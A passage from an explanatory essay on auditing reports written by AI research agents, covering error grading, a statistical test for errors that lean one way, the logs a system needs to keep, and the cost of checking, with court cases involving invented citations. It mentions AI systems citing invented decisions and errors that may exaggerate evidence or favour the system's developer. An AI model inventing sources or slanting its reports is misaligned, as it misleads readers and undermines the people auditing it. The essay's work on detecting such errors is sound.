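If agreement between readers is low, the auditor should clarify the grading instructions and start again, because the error rate would otherwise depend too much on who did the reading.

Auditors need to grade each error by severity, since a single error rate would count a wrong page number and an invented medical trial equally. Three levels may be enough: errors that could change a reader's decision, errors of detail, and faults that only make a claim harder to check.

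To test whether errors lean in one direction, the auditor chooses possible biases before reading, such as exaggerating the evidence or favouring the company that built the system. Suppose 30 of the errors change the strength of a claim, 24 making it stronger and 6 weaker. If both kinds were equally likely and the errors were independent, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 700 audits. The court inferred Irving's intent from how he handled the documents, but a consistent lean in an AI system's errors is a reason to look for a cause in its training, instructions or search results.

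### What the writing system must log

An auditor can't check everything from the finished report alone. Web pages change, and the report doesn't list sources that the system found but left out. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026) points out that a report can have accurate citations and still rest on an unrepresentative selection of evidence. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that some claims were supported only by pages that the system had retrieved but never cited.

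The system therefore needs to keep the following records.

| Record | Why an auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| Model version, settings, instructions and date | To know which system wrote the report and to run it again |
| Every search and its full list of results | To see whether the system overlooked contrary sources |
| The text of every page or excerpt it received, with the address and time | To check claims against what the system had, even if the page has since changed |
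| Failed attempts to open a page | To tell a missing source from one that the system never tried to read |
| Plans and notes passed between models | To find the step at which an error entered |
| The passage cited for each claim | To save the reader from searching a long page |
| Later edits by people or software | To avoid blaming the model for somebody else's change |

The notes matter because many research agents divide the work. One model plans the report, others search and write short notes on what they find, and another writes the final text from those notes. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), annotators compare each sentence with the plan, the research notes and the list of verified sources that the writing model received. If a note has the wrong date, fixing the writing model won't correct it. With the stored pages, an auditor could also remove or alter a source and run the system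 again to test whether the answer depended on it.

Logs should include every report, since a developer who chose which ones to keep could leave out the worst. The logs will also contain users' questions and sometimes confidential documents, so the developer has to restrict access and decide how long to keep the logs.

### What the checking costs

Checking that a source exists is easy. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free tool from the Free Law Project that compares all the citations in a brief with more than 18 million in its database.

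Most of the work is reading the sources to judge whether they support the claims. If two people each spend ten minutes per claim, a sample of 384 claims takes 128 person-hours, not counting the time to settle disagreements. Difficult sources take much longer. The defence in the Irving trial drew on three years of research, according to Salon's *Setting the record straight* (2000). An LLM judge can grade many more claims for less money, but people still have to grade a sample to measure and correct for its mistakes.

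In court, the other side often checks citations first, and judges can make the person at fault pay for the checking. After a lawyer in a Tulsa family case cited one invented decision and misrepresented another, the court ordered an audit of the firm's knowledge base, and the costs came to $20,752. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a judge in a Massachusetts insurance dispute barred a lawyer from the case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's legal costs. A chatbot user who finds a bad citation usually can't get compensation for the time spent checking it, so the developer or a large customer would have to pay for regular audits, unless a regulator required them.
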